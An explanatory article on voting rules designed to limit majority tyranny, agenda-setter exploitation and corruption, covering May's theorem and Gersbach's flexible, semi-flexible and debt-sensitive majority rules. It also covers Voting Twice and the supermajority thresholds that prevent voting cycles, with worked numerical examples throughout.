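# Voting rules against majority tyranny and corruption: flexible majorities, two-stage voting and agenda control

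## Majority rule, its failures and how alternatives are judged

A voting rule is a procedure for turning many people's votes into one decision. The most familiar is simple majority rule, under which a proposal passes if more than half of the votes support it, and otherwise the status quo remains. Parliaments, committees and referendums commonly use this rule. Its well-known weakness is that fifty-one people out of a hundred can vote themselves a small benefit that does severe harm to the other forty-nine, and whoever drafts the proposal can direct most of that benefit to themselves.

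Since about 2000, the economist Hans Gersbach of ETH Zurich and several co-authors have proposed rules meant to limit that damage while keeping most of what people value in majority voting. Some set a higher threshold, or required share of votes, for more drastic proposals. Others give the losers of one vote a special say in the next, let a randomly chosen group vote first, restrict what a proposer may propose, or bind politicians by contract. The work draws on social choice theory, which studies how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, and on political economy, which adds self-interested politicians and voters. In *Forms of new democracy*, Gersbach (2024) surveys two decades of these ideas and warns that only future research can show whether they will work outside the models.

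### May's theorem

The case for majority rule rests on more than habit. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that when a group chooses between two options, only one rule meets four modest-looking conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives them in their modern form:

- The rule must give an answer for every possible pattern of votes.
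- It must treat voters alike (anonymity): if two people swap ballots, the result stays the same.
- It must treat the options alike (neutrality): if everyone changes sides, so does the result.
- It must respond positively to each vote: if an option is winning or tied and one more voter moves towards it, that option wins.

*Kenneth O. May* (Hansen 2009), a set of lecture slides, gives May's own version of the proof, in which voters can be for, against or indifferent. Suppose equally many people vote yes and no. By anonymity only the totals count, so if everyone switches sides, the result stays the same. But neutrality requires the result to flip, so it must be a tie. If one indifferent person now votes yes, positive responsiveness breaks the tie in favour of yes, and further yes votes cannot undo it. The side with more votes therefore wins, which is majority rule.

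The theorem also implies that any other rule must give up at least one of the conditions. A two-thirds requirement for changing the status quo gives up neutrality, because the status quo can win with a third of the votes. People often accept this kind of bias, as they do in criminal trials, where juries start from a presumption of innocence. Unequal voting weights give up anonymity.

The theorem takes the two options as fixed, without accounting for who chose them, and the only information it uses about each voter is the direction of their vote.

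That second omission causes most of the harm. Suppose a proposal gives 51 people 1 unit each and takes 10 units from each of the other 49. It passes, 51 to 49, and leaves the group 439 units worse off. *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, explains in its chapter *Simple Majority Voting* that a passionate opponent's vote counts the same as a barely interested supporter's, although both might gladly strike a bargain.

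How much this matters depends on how unequal the stakes are. The Rae–Taylor theorem, named after the political scientists Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor, shows that majority rule gives each voter the best expected result if all voters gain equally from getting their way and are equally likely beforehand to prefer either option. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brighouse and Fleurbaey showed in 2010 that when stakes are unequal, the total gain is highest if each person's vote is weighted in proportion to their stake. This rule is close to useless in practice, because nobody can observe the stakes and everybody would have a reason to exaggerate their own. Much of the work on alternative rules looks for ways to learn something about voters' stakes when they can only vote yes, vote no or abstain.

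### Three harms

Tyranny of the majority is the harm a majority does to the minority it outvotes. Buchanan and Tullock illustrate it with a township of a hundred farmers who pay for local roads through a common tax and approve each repair by majority vote. If 51 of them combine, they repair only their own roads, while the other 49 go on paying. The 51 also repair too much, because a repair that costs the township 100 costs them only 51 in total. They will therefore approve work worth little more than half its price.

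The harm grows when the same people lose every time. Gersbach (2022), in *New Forms of Democracy*, the working-paper version of his survey, argues that repeated losers may stop accepting the decisions or stop voting altogether. He is also wary of giving the minority a veto as a remedy, because the minority could then block everything, and he regards tyranny of the minority as worse than tyranny of the majority.

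Exploitation by the agenda setter differs from majority tyranny, though the two often occur together. The agenda setter is the person or body that writes the proposal put to the vote. An agenda setter who needs only half the other votes can seek out the voters who need the least compensation, leave them no worse off than before, tax everyone else and keep the difference. The majority that passes such a proposal may gain almost nothing from it.

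Corruption here means voters selling their votes or office-holders using their position for their own ends. A bribed ballot no longer shows what the voter thinks of the proposal, so arguments that assume honest votes, including May's, lose their basis. The proposals in Gersbach's survey forbid the sale of votes for money, though a ban does not prevent attempts. With office-holders, his main concern is that incumbents can win re-election because voters know their names. This advantage lets them pursue private preferences that voters would punish in a closer contest.

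### The yardsticks

To say that one rule is better than another, one needs a standard, and the literature uses several that do not always agree.

Utilitarian welfare is the sum of everyone's gains and losses. The usual explanation of why a person who expects to lose should care about that sum comes from Buchanan and Tullock's chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*. They imagine people choosing a voting rule before they know which side of later votes they will be on. Such a person faces two kinds of loss. One is the harm that other people's decisions will do, which falls as more people have to agree and disappears under unanimity. The other is the time and effort spent bargaining, which rises with the number required and climbs steeply near unanimity, where each person can hold out for the whole gain. The sensible threshold minimizes their total.

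Nothing in this reasoning makes one half a special threshold. Buchanan and Tullock saw little reason to prefer 51 percent to 49, and thought that different matters call for different thresholds, with the highest for decisions that could take away people's property. They also used no notion of social welfare. Gersbach's models add one, the sum of everyone's results. A risk-neutral person with an equal chance of being any member of the group expects the average result, which is highest when the sum is highest. This argument fails for people who dislike risk, since they would accept a lower average to avoid the worst outcomes.

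A more awkward condition, which Buchanan and Tullock state themselves, is that people must be unable to predict which side they will be on. The argument is therefore weakest in societies with fixed racial, religious or class blocs, where tyranny of the majority is likely to be worst. People there can predict their side quite well, and the powerful bloc has no selfish reason to agree to a fair rule.

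A Pareto improvement makes someone better off and nobody worse off. This standard avoids weighing one person's gain against another's loss, but it is very strict. A project that helps thousands and slightly hurts one person fails unless somebody compensates that person. Raising money for compensation through taxes costs taxpayers more than the sum raised, because taxes distort what people do. Taxpayers give up 1 + λ for each unit of revenue, where λ is called the cost of taxation.

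A rule should also produce decisions that last. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a two-way majority vote. If people can arrange the options along a line, as with tax rates, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, then with an odd number of voters the middle voter's favourite is a Condorcet winner. Without such an order there may be no Condorcet winner, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The farmers' coalition is fragile in the same way, because the 49 can form a new majority by promising excellent roads to two of the 51.

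Lastly, voters may vote strategically, which means voting against their true preferences to get a better final result. They have no reason to do this in a majority vote between two options. A voter is pivotal if their single vote changes the result. A pivotal voter gets the option they vote for, and any other voter's ballot makes no difference. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that this changes with three or more possible winners. If such a rule accepts every set of preferences and always names a single winner, then either one person dictates the result or some voter will sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

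Dasgupta and Maskin add resistance to strategic voting to standard conditions such as anonymity and neutrality. They show that if any rule can satisfy all of these conditions for a given range of preferences, majority rule is the one that does. Voting in two rounds can reintroduce strategic voting even when each question is a yes or no, because a voter's first ballot may affect who gets to vote in the second round.

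### Five citizens and one project

This invented example uses the model in Gersbach (2007), *Minority Voting and Public Project Provision*, to show how the harms arise and how the criteria apply. Five citizens, A to E, value a public project at 9, 8, 6, 1 and −1, so E would rather not have it. All five know these values. The project costs 10, λ is 0.2, and the constitution caps each citizen's tax at 5. Any citizen may apply to write the proposal, and all five do because the proposer always gains. A fair lottery picks one, who proposes a project, taxes and any subsidies as a single package. The five then vote on the package by simple majority.

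The values add up to 23, and paying for the project takes 10 × 1.2 = 12 in taxes, so the best possible result is 23 − 12 = 11. This requires that the taxes pay only for the project.

Suppose the lottery picks A, who needs two more votes. B and C value the project at more than 5, so they will support it even if they pay the maximum. A can then tax D and E the maximum too, because the package passes by three votes to two even though both vote no. Four people paying 5 each give up 20, which yields 20 / 1.2 = 16.67 in revenue. The project costs 10, and A keeps the remaining 6.67.

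A could instead drop the project and take money from the others. A again needs only two other votes, so A would tax two people 5 each, leave the other two alone, and keep 10 / 1.2 = 8.33. Gersbach assumes that people who neither gain nor lose vote yes, but if they did not, A could win their votes with a cent each. A would do worse this way than with the project, which brings A 9 + 6.67 = 15.67.

D does better without the project, getting 8.33 rather than 1 + 6.67 = 7.67. E would get 5.67 with the project and 8.33 without it. A setter proposes the project only if it is worth at least 8.33 − 6.67 = 1.67 to the setter, whatever it is worth to the others. A, B and C meet this condition, but D and E do not.

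| Citizen | Value of the project | Result if A proposes (project, everyone else pays 5) | Result if D proposes (no project, A and B pay 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 15.67 | −5 |
| B | 8 | 3 | −5 |
| C | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | −4 | 8.33 |
| E | −1 | −6 | 0 |
| Total | 23 | 9.67 | −1.67 |

The total is again 9.67 if B or C proposes and −1.67 if E proposes, and only the winners change. The total of 9.67 is 1.33 less than 11, which is λ times the 6.67 that the setter takes. When D or E proposes, the group loses 1.67 on the transfer (λ times 8.33) and also forgoes a project worth 11.

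Nobody in this example breaks a law or takes a bribe. When A proposes, the majority harms D and E, but A gains far more than the two citizens whose votes pass the proposal, and that part of the harm comes from A's power to write it. Gersbach lists four ways a legislature can waste resources: adopting bad projects, adopting pure redistribution, rejecting good projects, and never proposing good projects. When D or E proposes under simple majority rule, the result is pure redistribution, and a good project is never proposed.

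Before the lottery, the expected total is 0.6 × 9.67 − 0.4 × 1.67 = 5.13, less than half of the 11 available. Someone who did not yet know which of the five they would be could expect about 1.03, compared with 2.2 under the best arrangement. The tax cap limits the loss when the setter only redistributes. The group then loses a third of the cap, so a cap of 15 would increase the loss from 1.67 to 5.

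Simple majority rule fails the Pareto standard whoever proposes. In Gersbach's model it yields a Pareto improvement only if the setter wants the project and every other citizen values it at no less than the tax cap, which rules out any group containing a D or an E. Yet these five could adopt a plan that hurts nobody. It taxes A and B 5 each and C 3.2, builds the project, and pays E 1 in compensation. The 13.2 in taxes covers 11 × 1.2, and the citizens end up with 4, 3, 2.8, 1 and 0. The total is 10.8, so compensating E costs the group only 0.2. No setter would propose this plan under simple majority rule, because each of them can get more in other ways. A two-stage rule that leaves the decision on taxes to the losers of the first vote brings the group close to it.

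## Flexible majority rules: the required majority depends on the proposal

Flexible majority rules are one way to allow for unequal stakes without changing the ballot. The share of votes a proposal needs depends on its content, so a modest change might pass with half the votes while a drastic one needs three quarters.

### The threshold formula

Suppose a share s of the voters supports a proposal. Each supporter would gain g from it, and each opponent would lose l. The proposal raises utilitarian welfare when s × g is larger than (1 − s) × l, which is the same as

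s > l / (g + l).

If each supporter gains 10 and each opponent loses 30, the threshold is 30/40, or 75%. With 75 supporters in a hundred, gains and losses both total 750, and one more supporter makes the gains larger than the losses. When supporters gain as much as opponents lose, the threshold is one half, in line with the Rae–Taylor theorem. For the proposal that gives 51 people 1 unit each and takes 10 from each of the other 49, the threshold is 91%.

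The threshold can also fall below half. If each supporter gains 30 and each opponent loses 10, a quarter of the votes is enough, so 26 people out of 100 can overrule the other 74. The arithmetic is sound because it adds up gains and losses without favouring the status quo, but such a rule is hard to defend in public. Much of the later design work tries to avoid this problem.

When people in the same camp gain or lose different amounts, g and l are averages. In the example of the five citizens, D's proposal passed by three votes to two although only D gained from it. The three supporters gain 2.78 on average and the two opponents lose 5, so the threshold is 64% and the proposal fails with 60% support. Every pure transfer fails under this rule because the cost of taxation makes the losses larger than the gains.

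A's proposal is different because it builds the project as well as leaving A with 6.67 in cash. The supporters gain 6.56 on average and the opponents lose 5, so the threshold is 43% and the proposal passes with 60% in favor. The formula only tests whether the whole package is better than the status quo, so a proposer with a worthwhile project can still add private gains to it. The losers get no compensation, so the rule serves utilitarian welfare but can fail the Pareto standard badly.

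Nobody can observe g and l, so a usable rule must base the threshold on an observable feature of the proposal, such as the amount of a public good, the total tax or the size of a deficit.

### Deciding a public good one unit at a time

Suppose a town is deciding how many kilometres of cycle path to build. Each citizen values a kilometre at either 10 or 2, and everyone pays an equal share of the cost. The first kilometre costs 3 a head, and the next three cost 5, 7 and 9. If a kilometre costs c a head, a high-value citizen gains 10 − c and a low-value citizen loses c − 2, so the threshold is (c − 2)/8.

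| Kilometre | Cost per head | Gain of a high-value citizen | Loss of a low-value citizen | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 37.5% |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 62.5% |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 87.5% |

The town votes on one kilometre at a time until a vote fails. High-value citizens always vote yes because even the fourth kilometre costs them less than 10, while low-value citizens always vote no. If 70% of the citizens are high-value, the first three votes succeed and the fourth fails. Three kilometres is also the best amount, because the average citizen values a kilometre at 7.6, which is more than the third one costs and less than the fourth one costs. The town gains 7.8 per citizen, compared with 6.4 under simple majority rule, which would build all four.

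If only 40% are high-value, the town builds nothing under simple majority rule and two kilometres, worth 2.4 a head, under the flexible rule. In either case, the town doesn't need to know beforehand how many high-value citizens it has, because it learns this from the point at which the voting stops.

Sincere voting is the best strategy here, however a citizen expects others to vote now or later. In the vote on the third kilometre, a high-value citizen's ballot matters only if the other yes votes are one short of the threshold. Voting no then fixes the path at two kilometres, while voting yes brings three or perhaps four, and the citizen prefers either to two. A low-value citizen prefers two kilometres to three or four, and so votes no.

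*Flexible Majority Rules in democracyville* (Gersbach 2017) surveys rules of this kind and shows that a sequence of votes with suitably rising thresholds reaches the optimum for any mix of two types. *Semi-flexible Majority Rules for Public Good Provision* (Gersbach and Tejada 2017) traces the idea of voting on small increments to Bowen in 1943.

The optimum depends on there being just two types, each wanting either as much as possible or as little as possible. Suppose instead that 40% of citizens value a kilometre at 6 and the rest at 2. The 40% vote yes to the second kilometre, which costs 5 a head, and clear the 37.5% threshold. But that threshold was calculated on the assumption that each yes voter gains 5. Here they gain only 1 each and the other 60% lose 3 each, so the town loses 1.4 a head.

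The procedure also gives small groups considerable power. If 20% of the town is high-value, that 20% can make everyone pay 3 for a first kilometre that the other 80% value at 2. A group of 15% can also block a fourth kilometre that 85% want. Both results maximize the total, but either can look like tyranny of the minority. In the 2017 survey, Gersbach suggests raising every threshold below one half to a bare majority. Even with two types, this can reduce the total, because the town with 40% high-value citizens would go back to building nothing and lose the 2.4 a head.

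### Semi-flexible rules: a default, then a qualified majority

Gersbach and Tejada (2024), in *Semi-flexible majority rules for public good provision*, look for a procedure that keeps the optimum but in which voting still ends only when a majority approves a proposal. Voters are again of two types, high and low. Each knows only their own type, and all share the cost equally.

With five voters, there can be zero to five high types, and each of these six cases has its own best amount of the public good. Call these amounts levels 0 to 5. Suppose a quantity x of the good costs x in total and is worth t × √x to a voter, where t is 1 for a low type and 4 for a high type. The six levels are then 6.25, 16, 30.25, 49, 72.25 and 100. Low types always prefer level 0 and high types level 5.

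The voting has two stages, and voters learn after each round only whether the procedure goes on, without seeing the count.

1. Stage 1 climbs from the bottom. Level 0 is the initial default. The voters decide whether to replace it with level 1, which takes one vote, then whether to move to level 2, which takes two votes, and so on up to level 5, which takes all five.
2. Stage 1 ends when a vote falls short or level 5 passes. The last approved level becomes the default for Stage 2.
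3. Stage 2 descends from the top. The voters decide whether to adopt level 5 and stop. If they do not, they vote on level 4, and so on down to level 0.
4. In Stage 2 a level at or above the default needs as many votes as its own number, and never fewer than three of the five. A level below the default needs all five.
5. If no level gets enough votes, the default takes effect.

| Level | Votes needed in Stage 1 | Votes needed in Stage 2 if level 2 is the default | Votes needed in Stage 2 if level 4 is the default |
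|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 | starting point | 5 | 5 |

Suppose four of the five members are high types. In Stage 1 their votes pass levels 1 to 4 but not level 5, so level 4 becomes the default. In Stage 2 level 5 fails again by one vote, and the four then adopt level 4, which is the best amount for a group with four high types.

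Now suppose only two voters are high types. Their votes pass levels 1 and 2 in Stage 1 but not level 3. In Stage 2 their two votes are too few to pass any of the six levels, so the default, level 2, takes effect, which is again the best amount.

These outcomes depend on how people vote in Stage 2. A high type votes to adopt any level at or above the default, since waiting can only bring a lower one. Adopting a level below the default requires a unanimous vote, so a single high type can block it until the default takes effect. Low types keep voting to continue, hoping for a lower level.

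Low types face their hardest choice just below the default. With level 2 as the default, a low type need not accept level 1 for fear of ending up with level 2. Their vote matters only if all four others vote for level 1, which no high type would do, so if it matters, everyone is a low type and they can safely wait for level 0. The incentives in Stage 1 are simpler. A higher default never leads to a lower final level, so high types try to raise it and low types try to keep it from rising.

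Gersbach and Tejada prove that the final level maximizes utilitarian welfare for any mix of the two types. They assume that voters reason backwards from the last round, drop any vote that can never do better than the alternative, and know that everyone else does the same. This is a lot to expect of real voters, but for Stage 2 it is enough to assume that nobody switches between "stop" and "continue" more than once.

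In this basic model Stage 2 only confirms the result of Stage 1, so the extra rounds need another justification. Part of it is procedural, since the process can adopt a level only with majority support and every level that could be the best one comes up for a vote. The second stage can also improve the result if people learn from the first. Suppose a poor town votes on a package of parks and renovations, and its low types would come to share the high types' view if enough of their neighbours wanted the package, because it would then attract tourists and businesses. Under the one-stage rule, the low types would still stop the climb early. Under the two-stage rule, they learn in Stage 1 how many high types there are, and Stage 2 opens with the highest level, which they may now support.

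One drawback is that a level can take effect without majority support. In the example with two high types, only two of the five ever voted for level 2, yet it took effect. Gersbach and Tejada consider variants in which each round makes voters slightly worse off, or in which Stage 2 repeats until some level reaches its threshold. Voters can then see that the default will win anyway and may all approve it when it comes up. Gersbach and Tejada show that this happens in at least one equilibrium of each variant, but there may be other equilibria in which it does not.

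The other drawback is the number of rounds. Five voters may need up to 11, and larger groups need more, so the full procedure suits a committee better than a country. Larger groups could skip levels that are almost certainly not the best, or vote only on a short list of levels proposed by parties, but the result would be somewhat less accurate.

With three types of voter, no procedure can always reach the optimum. The proof uses a small example with three voters, who may each be of type 1, 2 or 4. Their utilities have the same form as before, and the best amount is the square of the sum of their types, divided by 4. A voter of type 2 is almost certain that the other two are of type 1. If the type 2 voter votes honestly, the group gets (1 + 1 + 2)²/4 = 4, which is worth 2 × 2 − 4/3 = 2.67 to that voter. By acting like a type 4, the voter raises the amount to (1 + 1 + 4)²/4 = 9, which is worth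 2 × 3 − 3 = 3. The exaggeration benefits the voter but cuts the group's total utility from 4 to 3. By the revelation principle, a standard result in economics, if any procedure reached the optimum in equilibrium, then asking people for their type and acting on the answers would also reach it. Since that fails here, no other procedure can reach the optimum either.

Gersbach and Tejada partly solve this problem by running the two-stage procedure once for each pair of neighbouring types. On the levels between the favourites of a group of type 1s and a group of type 2s, voters of types 2 and 4 both want the highest level and vote alike, so the result reveals the number of type 1s. A second run, for types 2 and 4, reveals the number of type 4s. A lottery then picks one of the two results as the decision, with secret odds set by a preliminary vote. This yields an exact count of each type but usually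 not the best amount. If officials used the count to choose the amount, voters who foresaw this would exaggerate again. In a very large population, officials could run the procedure on a random sample, pay its members according to the result they would have got, and apply the count to everyone else.

### Taxed projects and what a court can verify

In all these examples everyone pays the same. A proposer who can also choose who pays has more room for abuse, as A's package showed, and a threshold alone does not stop this abuse. *Flexible Majority Rules* (Erlenmaier and Gersbach, 2001) introduced flexible thresholds together with three other rules for public projects: a ban on subsidies, a cost for the agenda setter, and a requirement that the state tax only people who voted with the winning majority.

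The ban on subsidies takes away A's 6.67 in cash. The limit on taxation voids any proposal that passes and taxes someone who voted against it, so people who would pay more tax than the project is worth to them can block it by voting no. Supporters will therefore accept a tax only up to the value they place on the project. The rule requires open ballots because the state needs to know how each person voted. The cost for the agenda setter keeps people who dislike the project from applying to write the proposal. Erlenmaier and Gersbach find that the combination is socially optimal in many cases.

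Gersbach (2011), in *On the limits of democracy*, asks how much the authors of the constitution must know for such a package to work. A share p of the citizens are winners, who value the project at Vh, and the rest are losers, who value it at Vl, which may be negative. The taxes come to T per head of the whole population. The threshold is

(T − Vl) / (Vh − Vl).

This is the earlier formula, l/(g + l), with taxes split equally, so a winner gains g = Vh − T and a loser loses l = T − Vl. Splitting the taxes differently doesn't change the total, so the threshold stays the same. If winners value the project at 10, losers value it at −2, and taxes are 4 per person, the threshold is 6/12, or 50%. With taxes of 7 per person, it is 9/12, or 75%.

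Gersbach applies the threshold to the share of people who pay tax. If that share is larger than the threshold, the proposal passes if all taxpayers vote for it. If it is smaller, the proposal needs everyone's consent.

When the constitution can state both Vh and Vl, the threshold depends only on T, which anyone can read in the proposal. When Vh is unknown, the rule still works with the highest tax in the proposal in place of Vh, because nobody votes for a tax above their own benefit.

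Suppose 60% of the citizens in the earlier example are winners. Taxing all of them equally means 6.67 each, and the threshold is 6/(6.67 + 2), or 69%, so the proposal fails. The agenda setter can instead charge a third of the winners 10 and the other winners 5. That also raises 4 per citizen, and it shows that some people value the project at 10 or more. The threshold falls to 50%, and the proposal passes. If only 45% were winners, the project would not be worth its cost, and no tax that winners would accept could bring the threshold below 50%. The method gives the right result in both cases, but it makes people with identical interests pay very different taxes just to show how much they benefit.

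The rule fails when Vl is also unknown, which is what Gersbach means by uncertainty in several dimensions. Suppose again that 60% of voters gain 10 each and taxes are 4 a head. If losers lose 2 each, the project yields 6 − 0.8 = 5.2 a head, which is more than the taxes, so it is worth doing. If they lose 6 each, it yields 3.6, which is less than the taxes, so it is not. In both cases the agenda setter can make the same proposal, and the same 60% vote for it. A rule based only on the proposal and the votes therefore cannot distinguish the two cases, and Gersbach proves that no constitution of this kind reaches the optimum in both.

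If the constitution's drafters know the winners' share and benefit and only the loss is uncertain, they can partly remedy the problem. They set the threshold slightly above 60%, so the agenda setter must win over a few losers, and they cap the compensation at the project's break-even loss. Here the cap is 5, because 6 − 0.4 × 5 = 4. Losers who lose 2 accept the compensation, and those who lose 6 refuse it.

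Gersbach also estimates the welfare gain from a varying threshold. In the example, the cost of the project and the share of winners vary at random, and λ is 0.3. Compared with the flexible rule, the best fixed threshold loses 53% of the welfare when a winner's benefit is 1 and 7% when it is 2. Flexibility thus matters most for projects that are often borderline. For projects with large benefits, a well-chosen fixed threshold leads to fewer serious mistakes.

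A fixed majority may be enough when costs and benefits are predictable. Gersbach (2010), in *Democratic Provision of Divisible Public Goods*, finds that a fixed supermajority reaches the optimum in a large economy without shocks to everyone's benefits or costs, if everyone except the agenda setter pays the same tax and the constitution bans subsidies. If such shocks are possible, the required majority has to vary with total tax revenue, and the result also needs a further technical condition.

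### Deficits, bank rescues and interest rates

Legislatures seldom know values like Vh and Vl, but a court can check the size of a deficit. Debt-sensitive majority rules therefore require a larger majority the more new debt a budget involves. The motive is that people who will repay the debt, including future generations, have little or no vote on it. A fixed limit is hard to enforce in a recession, and a loose one lets governments overspend in good years.

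Becker, Gersbach and Grimm (2010), in *Debt-sensitive Majority Rules*, model such a rule in two steps. Parliament first chooses a tax rate and a level of spending by simple majority. That budget then needs a majority that depends on its deficit. In one illustration, new debt of up to 0.5% of GDP needs 50% of the vote, debt between 0.5% and 2% needs 55%, and anything higher needs 67%. If the budget fails this second vote, parliament must choose one that adds no debt.

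In this model, the citizens who care most about public goods limit debt, because borrowing now leaves less money for public goods later. Citizens who care little about public goods prefer low taxes today and worry less about debt. The higher threshold therefore reduces debt only if tastes differ enough, some people value public goods highly, and debt sharply cuts future public goods.

Unlike a fixed limit, the rule allows a larger deficit in a downturn if enough legislators support it. Gersbach and Blieske reach a similar conclusion in *Debt-Sensitive Majority Rule as Stabilization Mechanism*, where the agenda setter also wants to hand out subsidies. More debt requires a larger coalition, and the agenda setter has to pay the groups in it, so borrowing to fund subsidies becomes less attractive. In their model, suitable thresholds limit debt optimally, and debt still rises in a recession.

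Requiring a larger majority can also have side effects, because a government short of votes can buy them with spending. *Mechanisms for the Control of Fiscal Deficits* examines a rule under which any deficit needs a supermajority in parliament. Under certain conditions, the rule does better than either a strict limit or no limit. Bargaining with the opposition can improve the outcome further when the government's majority is small. When the majority is large, bargaining distorts the mix of spending, and having no rule may be better. This paper too proposes a threshold that adjusts, in this case to the circumstances of the bargaining.

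Gersbach's Voting Twice splits the decision itself. In VoxEU's *Voting twice*, a 2009 article on the economics website, the procedure has two votes:

1. Before anyone drafts a budget, parliament votes on a ceiling for the year's deficit. The threshold could be 50% for no deficit, 55% for a deficit of 1% of GDP and 60% for 2%.
2. Later, parliament votes on the budget, which must stay under the ceiling and needs only a simple majority.

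A government with a bare majority could then pass its budget alone but would need support from the opposition to borrow more. Gersbach expects some restraint even with a simple majority in both votes, because the first vote shows who approved the debt. The article also mentions a stricter version in which the threshold depends on the total debt, so a heavily indebted government would have to run surpluses before it could easily pass a balanced budget. In another version, each member has two votes to use across both decisions, so members worried about debt could cast both on the ceiling.

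These proposals are still a sketch. In the 2022 survey, Gersbach writes that Voting Twice has no formal model and that finding the best rule for the first vote would take a research programme of its own. The VoxEU article adds that governments may use creative accounting to stay under the ceiling, and that today's voters may not want a rule that limits their own borrowing. To address the voters' reluctance, it suggests adopting the rule now and applying it only later, when it no longer affects the people who voted for it.

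Researchers have also proposed this approach for two other kinds of decision. In the 2022 survey, a committee deciding how to rescue a failing bank needs a larger majority the more of the cost taxpayers bear, rather than the bank's investors. *Flexible Majority Rules for Central Banks* (Gersbach and Pachl, 2004) proposes a threshold that rises with the size of the interest rate change, so less than half of the council could approve a small change. In the paper's model, this rule beats simple majority rule and can produce the best monetary policy in a variety of circumstances.

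### When a flexible threshold does not help

These proposals all require a quantity, such as a deficit, a tax total or an interest rate, so that the required majority can vary with its size. Gersbach accepts that the approach has little to offer when there are only two options. A referendum on whether to join a union of states, for example, has one proposal and therefore one threshold. Someone has to set that threshold in advance by estimating how much each side would gain or lose, and both sides have a reason to dispute the estimate.

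Small errors in the estimate do little harm, but large ones can do much more. Suppose each supporter gains 10 and each opponent loses 20, but the threshold is based on an estimated loss of 30. The threshold is then 75% when it should be 67%. A proposal with 70% support fails, and the group forgoes 7 − 6 = 1 per person. If each opponent would in fact lose only 2, the group forgoes 7 − 0.6 = 6.4 per person.

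Using a visible number in place of g and l adds a different kind of error. A court can confirm that a budget has a deficit of 2% of GDP, but that deficit may pay for a bridge that will serve people for fifty years or for gifts to the government's supporters. Both budgets would need 60% of the votes under the scale suggested for Voting Twice, although one does far more good than the other. A threshold that depends on a number also gives proposers a reason to manipulate it, by moving spending off the books or splitting a large proposal into several small ones.

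## Stability: cycles, split proposals and changes to the rule itself

So far each proposal has faced only the status quo, in a single vote or a fixed series of votes. In practice the losing side can raise a question again, a proposer can split a large change into smaller ones, and a majority can vote to change the voting rule.

### Three people and sixty francs

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo vote on how to divide 60 francs. Each cares only about their own share, and two votes are enough to replace one division with another.

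| Ann | Ben | Cleo | Who votes to move to the next row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 0 | Ben and Cleo |
| 0 | 40 | 20 | Ann and Cleo |
| 20 | 0 | 40 | Ann and Ben, who return to the first row |

An equal split is no safer, because Ann and Ben would both rather have 30 each. No division is safe, since someone always has a positive share that the other two can take and split between them.

Rubinstein (1980) notes in *Stability of Decision Systems under Majority Rule* that a system with no resting point might cycle forever. An agenda setter who controls the order of the votes can also stop the cycle wherever it suits them.

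Cycles can arise even when voters aren't greedy. When voters' favourites lie along a line, the middle voter's favourite wins, but this breaks down once a proposal must settle two quantities, such as spending on parks and on buses. Grofman and Feld restate a 1972 theorem by Davis, DeGroot and Hinich for voters who prefer the proposal closest to their favourite. A majority winner exists only if some voter's favourite is so central that every straight line through it has at most half the voters on each side. With three or more voters, such a winner almost never exists, and when it does, a small change in one voter's tastes can eliminate it.

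### How high the threshold has to be

A high enough threshold prevents cycles. With three options and a threshold above two thirds, a cycle would require A to beat B, B to beat C and C to beat A. Each result would have fewer than a third of the voters against it, so at least one voter would have supported all three. That voter would have to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no consistent ranking allows.

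The same argument with N options requires a threshold above 1 − 1/N. MacIver (2017) points out on his blog that no fixed supermajority therefore prevents cycles for every number of options. He also describes work by Balasko and Crès on how unlikely cycles become at high thresholds when preferences are random.

Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, found that when proposals settle d quantities, or dimensions, an unbeatable proposal always exists if the majority threshold is above d/(d + 1). At or below that level, some electorates have no unbeatable proposal. The result requires that the possible proposals form a bounded set without gaps or dents, and that voters have continuous, convex preferences, which roughly means that they like a compromise at least as much as the worse of the two proposals it combines.

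When voters decide on two dimensions, stability requires a majority of more than two thirds. For example, three equal districts might be choosing a parks budget and a bus budget, with their favourite combinations forming the corners of a triangle. Any current budget is off at least one side of the triangle, and moving it to the nearest point on that side brings it closer to the favourites of both districts at the ends. Two thirds of the voters therefore always want to move.

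Dividing money is the extreme case. With 100 people, 99 shares can vary freely and the last is whatever remains, so there are 99 dimensions and the threshold must exceed 99%. A threshold of 99% or less lets 99 people take the hundredth person's share.

Caplin and Nalebuff (1988), in *On 64%-Majority Rule*, showed that a much lower threshold is enough if the electorate has a certain amount of agreement. They restrict both the preferences of individuals and the way those preferences are distributed. In the simplest case, voters prefer the proposal closest to their favourite, and the favourites lie evenly across a region without holes or dents. The threshold then needs to exceed only

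1 − (d/(d + 1))^d.

The candidate for an unbeatable option is the average of all voters' favourites. A boundary halfway between this average and any rival proposal separates the average from the favourites of everyone who prefers the rival. If favourites are spread evenly over a region, the formula gives the largest share of them that such a boundary can separate from their average.

| Quantities to settle | Threshold must exceed, Greenberg | Threshold must exceed, Caplin and Nalebuff |
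|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 75% | 57.8% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 61.4% |
| Very many | Approaches 100% | Approaches 63.2% |

A 64% majority is still enough if voters' favourites thin out towards the edges, as in a bell curve. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, later proved under considerably weaker conditions that the average voter's favourite cannot be beaten under a 64% rule.

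The three districts violate the assumption because their voters form three clumps with nobody between them. A 64% rule would allow cycles among them. Permanent religious or ethnic blocs can form similar clumps.

### The price of stability

An option that no proposal can beat may still be a bad one, because a high threshold protects whatever is already in place. If Ann, Ben and Cleo require unanimity, they cannot overturn the equal split, but they also cannot overturn a division that gives Ann all 60 francs, since she will vote against any change.

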